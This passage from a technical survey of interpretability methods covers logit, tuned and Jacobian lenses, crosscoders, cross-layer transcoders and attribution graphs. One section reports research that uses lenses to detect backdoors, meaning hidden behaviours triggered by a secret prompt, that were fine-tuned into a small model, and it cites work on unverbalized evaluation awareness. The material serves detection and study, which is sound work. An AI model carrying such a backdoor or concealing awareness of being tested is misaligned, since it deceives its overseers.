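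Experiments that change the activations give stronger evidence than the lens alone. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) ran the logit lens and activation patching on the same prompts. With Norwegian Nynorsk as the target language, the probability of English function words rose from 0.01 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. For Russian, Cyrillic script stayed rare until layer 24. Patching mostly gave the same timing, so the shift isn't just an artefact of the lens. The paper describes the shift as a default towards English and other widely used languages in Latin script, which is a narrower claim than saying the model thinks in English. These language pairs all start from English, which may strengthen the effect.

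### Choosing a lens

| Question | Method | Map it uses | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would the model output if it stopped here? | Logit lens | Identity | Bias against the final output |
| What can one predict from this layer? | Tuned lens | Fitted to the output probabilities | A translator trained on embeddings alone |
| What will this activation become at another layer? | Regression | Fitted to the later activations | Accuracy on new text, compared with the identity |
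| Which components wrote the answer? | Direct logit attribution | Identity, along the direct path | Patching, on varied prompts |

The logit lens is a good first look because it needs no training and adds no knowledge of its own. If it shows nothing at layer 10, the content may still be there in other directions. Its agreement with the final output is worth plotting by layer before interpreting any single word. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between scripts, uses the lens only on the last ten layers, where the decoded text is legible. It treats the results as evidence that information is decodable, not that it has a causal effect.

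Several warning signs are cheap to look for:

- The same few tokens come up on unrelated texts, or the input token keeps coming up.
- Decoded predictions improve abruptly at the last layer or two, which suggests a change of directions more than a sudden decision.
- A translator does nearly as well on the embeddings as it does at the layer in question.
- Refitting the lens on another corpus changes the words it gives.
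- Large attributions cancel, or stay the same when the component's input changes.

If the tuned lens decodes an answer at an earlier layer than the logit lens does, the earlier layer shows only when the answer became predictable. To find out when the model starts to depend on it, researchers have to change the activation at that layer and check whether the output changes accordingly.

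## Decoding a middle layer by its causal effect: the Jacobian lens

A tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, so it can produce an answer before the model has computed it. The Jacobian lens, which isn't trained this way, measures how small changes at a layer affect the end of the network, averages those effects over many texts, and uses the average to decode the layer's activations. This replaces the logit lens's identity map with a causal one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and tested it mainly on the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

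### Building the lens

Suppose the activation at layer l and position t changes slightly. The change passes through the later layers at that position, and attention carries it to later positions too. To first order, its effect on the last activation at position t′ is the Jacobian ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(l, t). Averaging over t, over every t′ from t onwards and over about a thousand prompts gives a single matrix for the layer:

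M(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Jacobian lens: softmax(U · Norm(M(l)·h(l)))

If M(l) is the identity, this is the logit lens.

A Jacobian from one prompt combines the model's general tendency to say a word with effects specific to that prompt. For example, strengthening the representation of "Paris" raises the score of "yes" in a prompt that asks for "yes" if the city is Paris, and the score of "France" in a prompt about national capitals. Averaging over many unrelated texts mostly cancels these specific effects and leaves the tendency to say "Paris" itself, now or later in the text.

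The prompts are 128 tokens long and resemble pretraining text. Each needs one backward pass per dimension of the stream, so a model of width 4,096 needs about four million passes in total, which can be batched. Far fewer prompts may be enough, since Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens beat the logit and tuned lenses with only ten. For Sonnet 4.5, they measured effects on the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise.

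The released code differs slightly from the formula. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the code sums over later positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where activations are atypical. The final normalization removes any overall change of scale, but summing still gives more weight to positions near the start of a text because more positions follow them.

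The lens also gives each token a direction at each layer, v = M(l)ᵀ·u, where u is the token's unembedding direction. The inner product of v with an activation is the token's score, up to the normalization scale. The same vector can be used for steering. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, to first order, v is the direction that raises the token's average score fastest, because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average. This result requires u to include the learned weights of the final normalization, and it ignores the division step in that normalization.

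M(l)·h(l) adds up the effects that the parts of the current activation would have if each were a small addition to the residual stream. It is not an estimate of the last activation, because the lens leaves out the constant term that a full first-order approximation would include.

### Reading a prompt

To apply the lens to a prompt, one runs the prompt through the model, applies the lens to the activation at each layer and position, and lists the top tokens. Gurnee and colleagues do this at 25 evenly spaced layers, which they number by depth from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the network.

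Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens gave "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens's top-ranked token was 21 at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the model depended on these values at the same depths.

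The words can also be about something other than the text being written. When Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens gave "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in the middle of the word "crookedly". In the last few layers it switched to the next piece of that word.

Gurnee and colleagues propose that these words show the contents of a "global workspace", a small set of representations that the model can put into words and uses in many later computations.

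### Editing in lens coordinates

Lens vectors can also replace one concept with another in an activation. To exchange "spider" for "ant" at a given layer:

1. Put the two lens vectors for that layer side by side in a matrix V.
2. Compute c = V⁺·h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. This gives two numbers, the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation. The pseudoinverse is necessary because the vectors usually overlap, and plain inner products would count the overlap twice.
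3. Swap the two numbers and add V·(swapped c − c) to the activation.

If the coordinates are 3 and 0.5, the edit subtracts 2.5 times the "spider" vector and adds 2.5 times the "ant" vector. Anything at right angles to both vectors stays the same. Since each layer has its own pair of vectors, researchers can apply the edit to a range of layers without assuming that the layers share a basis.

In the example, this changed the answer from "8" to "6". On 50 similar two-step questions, the answer that fits the new concept ranked first after the swap in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model still had to compute the answer from the new concept, rather than the "ant" vector already containing some of the answer "6".

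The same edit, replacing "France" with "China", changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. But across 16 question templates about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept was already weak in the lens, especially with number words.

Gurnee and colleagues also built concept vectors from average activations, without using the lens. They split each vector into a part that a few lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder, then repeated the swaps with each part.

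| What they swapped | Model names the new item (top five) | Two-step answer changes (top one) |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| The part that lens vectors reproduce | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |

The first part held only 6–7% of the variance in the naming test and roughly 10–15% in the two-step test. When Gurnee and colleagues held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to zero in the naming test and 6% in the two-step test, so the remainder had worked mainly by causing later layers to write the concept along lens directions.

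The naming result partly follows from the method, which chooses lens vectors for their effect on the words the model outputs. The two-step result is better evidence because the edited concept is not the word the model has to output.

### Against the logit and tuned lenses

For the main comparison, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the input nor the output. They covered two-step questions, translation, order of operations, rhyme planning, associations and typos. A lens counted as recovering a concept if it ranked the concept among its top k tokens at any layer, at one position chosen in advance. The score combines the recovery rates over many values of k, and is 1 if the concept always ranks first.

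The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets and the tuned lens lowest. The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens by a modest margin on two-step questions and associations and by a substantial margin on the other four sets. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes, where the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break.

One two-step prompt shows the difference between the lenses. The Jacobian lens gave "color" in the early part of the coherent range, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, so a researcher relying on it could have concluded that the model answered without first identifying the planet.

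This benchmark favours a lens that doesn't predict the output, because the correct concept is never the next token. When Gurnee and colleagues measured agreement with the model's own predictions, the tuned lens agreed most at every depth, as expected from its training. The Jacobian lens agreed less than even the logit lens through most of the network, probably partly because it lacks a constant term. It is therefore a poor choice for early exit, even if it shows intermediate steps well.

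The causal tests don't depend on decoding the right word. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction. Swaps along Jacobian-lens directions also changed the answer more often in all three model sizes.

The angle between the Jacobian and logit lenses' vectors for the same token gives an idea of how wrong the identity map is. The vectors are almost at right angles in the first third of the network. Their cosine rises to around 0.7, or 45 degrees, between about layers 38 and 58, and approaches 1 near the output. At a cosine of 0.7, the two lenses still disagree on most top tokens. The logit lens's readouts move closer to the Jacobian lens's in later layers, and Gurnee and colleagues consider the logit lens very useful in practice, more so than the tuned lens.

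They also found that the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity in the first third of the network. The tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there comes almost entirely from its offset, which is the same for every input. A good prediction score in early layers therefore doesn't show that the tuned lens has decoded anything from the activation.

### Where the readouts make sense

In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gives coherent readouts from about layer 38 to layer 92. Near the start of this range, the token scores concentrate sharply on a few words, the top word starts to persist across neighbouring positions, and the lens vectors spread over many more dimensions. Near the end, agreement between the readout and the model's next token rises steeply.

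The narrow spread of the early vectors helps explain why the first third is noisy. If M(l) has only a few strong directions, the vectors M(l)ᵀ·u for thousands of tokens lie almost entirely in the span of those directions, and the lens distinguishes the tokens poorly. This fits the low effective rank that Fernando and Guitchounts found for Llama's map through all its layers.

The early layers may lack concepts that the model could put into words, or they may hold them in a form that the lens misses. To look for a change between layers without relying on the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. The model does change how it represents the country around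 that depth, but this doesn't show that earlier layers lack such concepts. With unmixed names, the lens began to identify the country after only a few layers.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applied this range to another model, mapping 38% to 92% of depth onto the 63 layers of its own fitted lens. Fixing the range in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever layers give the best result. But reusing the range assumes the boundaries fall at the same relative depths in both models, which one could check by computing how peaked the readouts are at each layer.

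A concept's direction may change even within the coherent range. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens vectors of different layers with CKA and found a long block of similar layers in the middle. This shows that tokens keep similar relations to one another across those layers. But CKA ignores rotation, so the vector for "France" could still turn between layers 40 and 80, and the layers could share a workspace in their sense without sharing a basis.

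### Concepts that aren't single tokens

The lens has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so a concept whose name takes several tokens has no vector of its own. "Blackmail", for instance, appears only as the fragment "black". The lens also lists words without showing how they are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all appear without any indication of which belongs to which. At some positions, Gurnee and colleagues could not interpret the top tokens.

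They tried two extensions. One, the template lens, covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes passages that lead up to it and stop just before it. The word's template is the model's average activation at the end of those passages, corrected for the mean and covariance of all the passages. This lens decoded "blackmail" directly. Swapping the templates for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German", which swapping the vectors for the names' first tokens could not do.

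The oracle lens produces whole phrases, such as "this dosage be toxic" for a prompt about an overdose. It uses one model trained to propose phrases and another to convert them into templates. Its phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in activations, after rescaling to equalize the variance across directions. It needs much more computation than the other two.

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to combine several single-token words. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) uses four directions to represent ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. Each direction starts as the average lens vector of words that express that uncertainty, minus the average for words that express certainty. The four are then adjusted to make them perpendicular. Adding these directions could make a model hesitate over simple questions, so they affect its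 behaviour as well as describing it. The adjustment makes the directions easier to use together, but it moves each one away from the average effect of its words.

### One matrix for every context

An average map can differ from the map in every context. Suppose the later layers rotate a vector 60 degrees clockwise in half of all contexts and 60 degrees anticlockwise in the other half. The average map is then half the identity, so it shrinks the vector without turning it, which doesn't happen in any context.

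*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a real concern. In four open models, the singular values of the average Jacobian, which measure how strongly it amplifies different directions, were visibly different from those of the Jacobians for individual inputs.

They also worked out which directions survive averaging. For a direction v of length one, the length of M·v is the product of three quantities:

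‖M·v‖ = a · ρ(position) · ρ(context)

Here a is the average size of the effect in each context and at each later position. The two ρ values run from 0 to 1 and measure how consistent the effect's direction is, first across later positions and then across contexts. In the example with 60-degree turns, a is 1 and ρ(context) is 0.5, so the average effect has length 0.5.

The lens therefore favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across positions and texts. A direction that represents a document's subject is a plausible example. The lens may miss a concept whose effect is strong but depends on context, so a concept's absence from a readout is weak evidence that the model isn't using it. In tests on small synthetic models, changing how consistently a hidden variable behaved altered the lens's response as the theory predicted.

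Ostrow and colleagues also propose lenses for detecting periodic effects across tokens. Each lens multiplies the Jacobian at a distance of τ tokens by e^(−iωτ) before averaging. Setting ω = 0 gives an ordinary average. When ω = π, the factor alternates in sign at each token, so the lens responds to effects that reverse from one token to the next.

The average is still right for its intended purpose, because M(l)·v is exactly the average first-order effect of adding v, even if no single context shows that effect. But averaging can distort measurements of drift. At the position where the change is made, the identity term from the residual connection is the same in every context, so averaging never cancels it, while effects that differ between contexts partly cancel. The average map can therefore look closer to the identity than the maps for individual texts, so the 45 degrees between the Jacobian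 and logit lenses may understate how far directions turn in a given text.

### Why a fitted map can disagree with a causal one

Regression and the average Jacobian both produce a matrix, and it is easy to treat them as two estimates of the same thing. For a layer that writes w in response to an activation h, they are

fitted: A = average of w·hᵀ, times the inverse covariance of h (with means subtracted)

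causal: J = average of ∂w/∂h

Without the normal distribution that Stein's lemma requires, regression and the average derivative can give very different results, even in one dimension. Suppose w = h³ and h is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Then w always equals h, so regression predicts w perfectly with a slope of 1. But the derivative of h³ is 3 at both points, so a small change to h changes w about three times as much as the regression slope implies. If h were normal with the same mean and variance, both methods would give 3.

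This kind of gap explains the cosine of 0.44 that Oskin measured in single layers, which rose to 0.98 on normally distributed activations. Matching the activations to a normal distribution changed the direction of the fitted matrix's rotating part by about 65 degrees but reduced its size by less than a fifth, so the shape of the distribution affected where the fitted map sent directions more than how far it turned them.

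The figure of 0.44 compares only what the layer adds. Both complete maps also include the identity, so they agree better than 0.44 suggests, especially where the layer adds little. Over many layers, attention creates another difference between the maps. If an activation tends to occur in texts where a later layer will copy a particular name from an earlier position, regression can use the activation to predict that name. The Jacobian leaves out this correlation, because changing the activation wouldn't change the name stored at the earlier position. This may be one reason why tuned lenses already show the final answer at middle layers.

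Yan and colleagues used Stein's lemma to explain the Jacobian lens as an approximate least-squares map from an activation to the output. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from normally distributed. The drop from 0.98 to 0.44 in Oskin's result supports the objection, at least for single layers.

The two kinds of map can still give similar results in practice. The template lens is a fitted method that would approximate the Jacobian lens if activations were normally distributed. It recovered and swapped single-token concepts about as well as the Jacobian lens but, like the tuned lens, sometimes gave the final answer too early. A fitted map may therefore be good enough to identify a concept, but a claim about when the model computes it needs causal evidence.

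### Variants, and lenses used on other models

The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, tries to reduce the noise from averaging over very different contexts. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight averages into a single matrix for that layer, using weights that can be negative. It chooses the weights so that the lens recovers known intermediate concepts on a set of training questions. It also modifies the backward pass to stop noise from building up in the normalizations and MLPs.

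This makes the J++-lens partly a fitted map. A negative weight subtracts a change's effect in one cluster, so the total is no longer an average effect. That is acceptable for a decoder that finds the right words, but the steepest-direction argument for steering with lens vectors no longer applies.

Petrowitsch and colleagues used both lenses to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. They fine-tuned several backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, subtracted the original weights from the new ones, and extracted the directions that the fine-tuned layers wrote most strongly. They decoded those directions with lenses fitted to the original model. The J++-lens put a word for the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, and ranked it higher than the logit lens did in all 12. The ordinary Jacobian lens usually improved the ranking within a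 layer but rarely improved the combined ranking, because it raised the same unrelated tokens at many layers.

Using the original model's lens assumes that fine-tuning has left the later layers' response to a direction mostly unchanged. The results support this for narrow fine-tunes of one small model, but they don't show that a lens carries over to a model with much more additional training. The score also depends on the hidden behaviour's target word, which a real investigator wouldn't know. Braun and colleagues more cautiously use a published lens where one exists for the model and estimate a new one otherwise.

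Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, fitted lenses to open models of the Mamba family, which carry information between positions in a recurrent state instead of through attention. A lens on the recurrent state of Mamba-2 outperformed the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses on the residual stream on all six sets of prompts from the original comparison. For order of operations, it scored 0.795, against 0.460 for the Jacobian lens on the stream. In such models, a poor readout from the stream may mean the concept is stored elsewhere.

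Wang and Reid's edits worked less well than their readouts. The coordinate swap changed answers only sometimes, and its success varied between tasks and models. They also tested a simpler edit, which removes the activation's component along the source vector and adds the same amount of the target vector. If that component is negative, this edit pushes the activation away from the target, so they used the component's absolute value instead. In all five models, this version made the model name the target concept more often than the coordinate swap did. On two-step questions, however, the model often answered with the target concept instead of the answer that should have followed from it.

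## Finding features that span layers: multi-layer autoencoders, crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

A lens describes an activation in words from the vocabulary, so it can miss concepts that no single token names. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of concepts from the activations. It rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few learned feature directions:

f = ReLU(E·h + b)

h ≈ D·f + c

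Each row of E is a feature's reading vector, and each column of D is its output vector. The list f holds one number per feature, called its activation. Most activations are zero because training limits or penalizes active features.

Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder at each layer. A concept that stays in the residual stream for 20 layers may then appear as 20 features, and nothing in the training links them. Several designs try to connect the layers, and they differ in what they hold fixed:

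| Design | What the layers share | What each layer has of its own | Map between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer autoencoder | Reading and output vectors | Feature activations | Identity |
| Residualized autoencoders | No features | A whole autoencoder | One fitted map for all features |
| Crosscoder | Feature activations | Reading and output vectors | Fitted separately for each feature |
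| Cross-layer transcoder | Feature activations, computed at one layer | Output vectors for each later MLP | Fitted separately for each feature |

### One set of directions for every layer

The multi-layer autoencoder makes the strongest assumption. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single autoencoder on activations from every layer, treating each layer as a separate training example. E, D and both offsets are the same at all depths:

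f(l) = TopK(E·h(l) + b)

h(l) ≈ D·f(l) + c

TopK keeps only the k largest values, where k is usually 32 in their experiments. The loss is the share of variance that the reconstruction misses, plus a small term that reactivates unused features. If the shared-basis assumption held, a feature would become active at some layer and stay active as long as the concept remained in the residual stream.

Lawson and colleagues treated a feature's activations across the layers as a distribution and computed the variance of the layer number, which is zero if the feature is active at only one layer. Over 10 million tokens, the average variance for a single feature was 54–88% of the total across all features. On a single token, the variance was about 1–10% of the same feature's variance over all tokens. If a 24-layer model had activity spread evenly over its layers, and 70% and 5% were typical values, a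 feature's active layers would have a standard deviation of about 6 layers across many tokens, but little more than 1 on any one token.

A typical feature is therefore active for only a few layers on each token, at a depth that varies from token to token. Drift would produce this pattern, because if a concept's direction rotates by 29 degrees per layer, as in Oskin's models, another feature's reading vector soon matches it better and the first feature drops out of the top 32. But the model might also represent some concepts for only a few layers. Activity at many depths across different tokens doesn't prove that a direction keeps its meaning either, since the same direction could encode one concept at layer 3 and another at layer 18.

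To allow for drift, Lawson and colleagues applied tuned-lens translators to the activations before the encoder and inverted them after the decoder. They expected features to be active at more layers. Instead, the variance across many tokens fell to 37–41% of the total. The share for a single token rose, and their plots showed features covering modestly more layers.

Part of that rise follows from how the ratios are defined, because a feature's variance across tokens is the numerator of the first and the denominator of the second. If that variance falls from 70% to 40% of the total, the second ratio rises by 75% even if nothing changes on individual tokens.

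The result is a weak test of drift, because translators don't have to align directions that barely affect the output, and many of the autoencoder's features may lie along such directions. Lawson and colleagues still consider drift a significant obstacle to finding meaningful variables with these autoencoders.

### Subtracting what a fitted map predicts

A regression between the layers themselves doesn't have this bias towards the output. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, use one to separate new content from old. They choose a few layers and fit an affine map from each one to the next, using half a million tokens. They then train the later layer's autoencoder only on what the map fails to predict:

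r(m) = h(m) − (A·h(l) + c)

They reconstruct the full activation at layer m by passing the reconstruction from layer l through the same map and adding the autoencoder's output. Each layer has its own features, and A carries everything else forward.

The maps explained a large share of the variance in the later activations, and in Gemma-2-9B this share fell as the layers got further apart. In Pythia-1.4B, with layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, the residualized autoencoders recovered less of the original variance than ordinary ones (78–86%, against 82–90%). But when Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at all four layers with reconstructions computed from clean activations, the model predicted better with the residualized autoencoders than with ordinary ones at every sparsity level. With 320 active features per layer, the prediction loss was 2.398, against 2.260 for the intact model.

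In actual use, later layers receive activations that earlier replacements have already changed. In that setting, ordinary autoencoders did better than residualized ones with few active features, but worse with 160 or more. The damage from replacing several layers together was also closer to the sum of the damage from replacing each one alone.

"New" here means only statistically unpredictable from earlier layers. If "Paris" at layer 6 nearly always leads the model to compute "France" by layer 12, the regression predicts "France" and removes it from layer 12's training target. The later autoencoder is then unlikely to learn a feature for "France", even though the model computed it between the two layers. The method is better suited to replacing several layers at once than to finding where the model computes a concept.

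### Shared activations, separate directions

A crosscoder drops the requirement that a feature keep its direction. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compute one activation per feature from all the layers together, then use it to reconstruct every layer:

f = ReLU(Σ E(l)·h(l) + b), summed over layers

h(l) ≈ D(l)·f + c(l)

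loss = Σ ‖error at layer l‖² + Σ f(i) · (‖d(i,1)‖ + ‖d(i,2)‖ + …)

The vector d(i,l) is feature i's output vector at layer l. The second part of the loss adds up these vectors' lengths, so the loss increases with each extra layer a feature writes to. A feature's output vectors at different layers share only the activation f(i). In a crosscoder, a feature counts as the same at two depths if it is active on the same tokens, whereas in a multi-layer autoencoder it must have the same direction.

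This makes drift observable. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model and compared each feature's output vectors across depth. Most features' directions were much more stable than chance but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the vectors stayed long. Some features kept nearly the same direction wherever their vectors were long, while others persisted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly.

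Results from a second crosscoder, which covered the residual stream before an MLP and the MLP's output, suggested one cause. Many features appeared in both places, but a feature's two directions were only weakly related on average. The MLP seems to pass many features on, changing only their direction.

The drift measured with a crosscoder could be too high. If "Paris" and "France" always occur together in the training text, one feature can reconstruct "Paris" at early layers and "France" at late ones, and its output vector will appear to change direction. The crosscoder measurement still agrees with the earlier ones, which avoid this problem because they used labelled concepts.

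Sharing activations across layers also reduces the number of features needed. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders, which shows how much the autoencoders duplicate one another. However, at large training budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss.

Lawson and colleagues tried a similar design before settling on their own. They objected that attention changes what a token position encodes, from mostly the word itself in early layers to properties of the context in later ones, so a single list of features may not suit every layer. Researchers also can't tell from a crosscoder's activations at which layer a feature appears, because each feature has only one activation for all layers, so they have to infer it from the lengths of the output vectors.

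### Which layers a crosscoder feature depends on

Those lengths can mislead. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, compared two versions of a measure they call coherence:

coherence = (sum of a feature's scores over the layers) / (its largest score)

For norm coherence, the score at each layer is the length of the output vector there. For functional coherence, it is the average relative change in the feature's activation when that layer's input is set to zero. Both coherence measures range from 1 to the number of layers. For example, in an eight-layer model, scores of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 at four layers and zero at the other four would give a coherence of 2.

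In a crosscoder for eight layers of Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 and functional coherence about 2. Features wrote to all eight layers but mostly depended on one or two. Demou and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which treats each layer's vectors as independent parameters and doesn't penalize a feature for relying on a single layer.

They built every feature's vectors from a small set of factors shared across features and layers. During training, they also hid each layer's input with a probability of 5%, while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct that layer. Using both changes roughly doubled functional coherence, but the shared factors alone did not raise it. The number of features that a language-model judge rated as meaningful concepts also rose, from 405 to 3,319 in Gemma2-2B.

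Sparse probing, which tests how well individual features pick out labelled categories, gives a different ranking. The average F1 scores for Gemma2-2B were:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Standard crosscoder | 51.2 |
| Separate autoencoders | 64.8 |
| Factorized crosscoder | 81.9 |
| Factorized crosscoder with hidden layers | 73.0 |

The version without hidden layers performs best, so the improvement in probing probably comes from the shared factors rather than from features that depend on more layers. Sharing factors assumes that different features' directions change with depth in related ways. Oskin's results support this, since one rotation per pair of layers mapped a whole set of concepts between them. The fmxcoder results come from eight middle layers of each model and one training run per variant.

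A feature with low functional coherence may still be present in the other layers. Neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, so reading one of them may be enough to detect a concept that is present in all eight. The long output vectors help to reconstruct the other layers, but they aren't evidence that several layers build the feature together, which was one of the things crosscoders were meant to find.

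### Cross-layer transcoders

Autoencoders and crosscoders describe what activations contain, whereas a transcoder describes an MLP's computation by using sparse features to predict the MLP's output from its input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to trace how features at one layer drive features at another.

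With one transcoder per layer, the traces contain many repeated steps. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and found a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. This may happen partly because the residual stream grows in magnitude with depth, so a model has to keep amplifying a concept for later layers to read it clearly.

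Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and has a separate output vector for the MLP at that layer and for every later MLP:

f(l) = JumpReLU(E(l)·h(l))

predicted output of MLP m = Σ D(l→m)·f(l), summed over layers l up to m

loss = Σ ‖error at MLP m‖² + λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖d(i)‖ · f(i))

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The vector d(i) is the concatenation of all of feature i's output vectors, and λ and c are constants. For the Copenhagen prompt, the cross-layer version replaced the chain with features at layer 1. The average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders.

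They trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest transcoder for the research model replaced all of that model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test prompts were all ones where the original model had been right but less than 80% confident. Per-layer transcoders with the same number of features did worse. This advantage may not hold for every model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two kinds behaved very similarly in an image model, and that both got worse when they replaced every layer.

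The separate output vectors avoid the assumption that a concept keeps its direction, but they add many parameters. Each feature needs one for every MLP from its own layer onwards, so the average number per feature is about half the number of layers in the model. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that a set of linear maps between layers, shared by all features, might provide most of the benefit. Trying this would directly test how far one fitted map can replace a separate map for each feature.

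Features do use their output vectors for later layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined open cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Most features that didn't match a single MLP unit had more than 80% of their output length in vectors for later layers. This isn't surprising for features in early layers, because a feature with equally long output vectors for 16 MLPs would have more than 90% of its output length in later layers.

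### Virtual weights

To trace a circuit, one needs to know how strongly a feature s at one layer affects a feature t at a later one. The simplest measure is the virtual weight, here between two features instead of two layers. For ordinary transcoders, it is the dot product of s's output vector with t's reading vector. For cross-layer transcoders, one first adds up the output vectors that s has for every MLP before t:

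V(s,t) = (Σ d(s,m)) · e(t), summed over MLPs m from s's layer up to the one before t

Multiplying V by the activation of s gives the contribution of s to t along the direct residual path. V is the same for every prompt, so it separates the part of a circuit that depends on the input from the part that doesn't.

Virtual weights use the identity map, which is already correct for the direct path between two layers. One proposed correction for drift replaces the identity with a translator, changing d·e to (T·d)·e, where T is a fitted map between the two layers. This would introduce an error into the direct path. In a graph that includes the layers in between, it would also count those layers' responses twice, because they already have their own features and edges.

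The total effect needs a correction, but an averaged Jacobian is a better choice for it than a fitted translator. Translators are more useful for matching features that encode the same concept at different layers. A tuned-lens translator maps to the final layer, so comparing layers 10 and 14 would require applying layer 10's translator and then the inverse of layer 14's.

A more serious problem with virtual weights is interference. Millions of features share a stream with a few thousand dimensions, so almost every pair overlaps to some degree. Ameisen and colleagues found that even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. These weights probably have no effect on the model.

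They reduce the problem by scaling each weight according to how often the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V(s,t) · (average of f(s)·f(t)) / (average of f(t))

This adjustment made many of the strongest connections easier to interpret. But it can promote tiny weights between features that often occur together, and it handles inhibition badly. If feature s always switches feature t off, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero.

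### Why attribution graphs are exact for one prompt

An attribution graph shows how features, token embeddings and output scores are connected on a single prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model, then make a local replacement model in which:

- the transcoder takes the place of the MLPs;
- attention patterns and normalization scales stay at the values from the original run;
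- an error term at each layer and position adds back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

Everything that feature t reads is then a sum of earlier writes. A write can reach t unchanged along the residual path, or it can pass through attention heads, each of which now multiplies it by a fixed matrix. Adding up all these routes gives one matrix K, so each edge is

edge(s→t) = f(s) · Σ (K(m)·d(s,m)) · e(t), summed over MLPs m before t

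Every step is linear, so the edges into t add up exactly to its input before the threshold. Along the residual path alone, K is the identity, and the edge equals the virtual weight times the activation of s. K is a causal map only for a model whose MLPs don't respond to upstream changes and whose attention patterns are fixed.

The error terms guarantee that the replacement model matches the original on the prompt itself, however good or bad the transcoder is. If all the transcoder's output vectors were zero, the error terms would supply the entire output of every MLP, and the replacement model would still give the original answer. Evidence about the mechanism therefore has to come from changing something and comparing the results.

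Freezing attention also removes part of the explanation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt".

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same changes in the original and replacement models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Attention stayed frozen in these tests, so they don't cover effects that depend on where the model attends.

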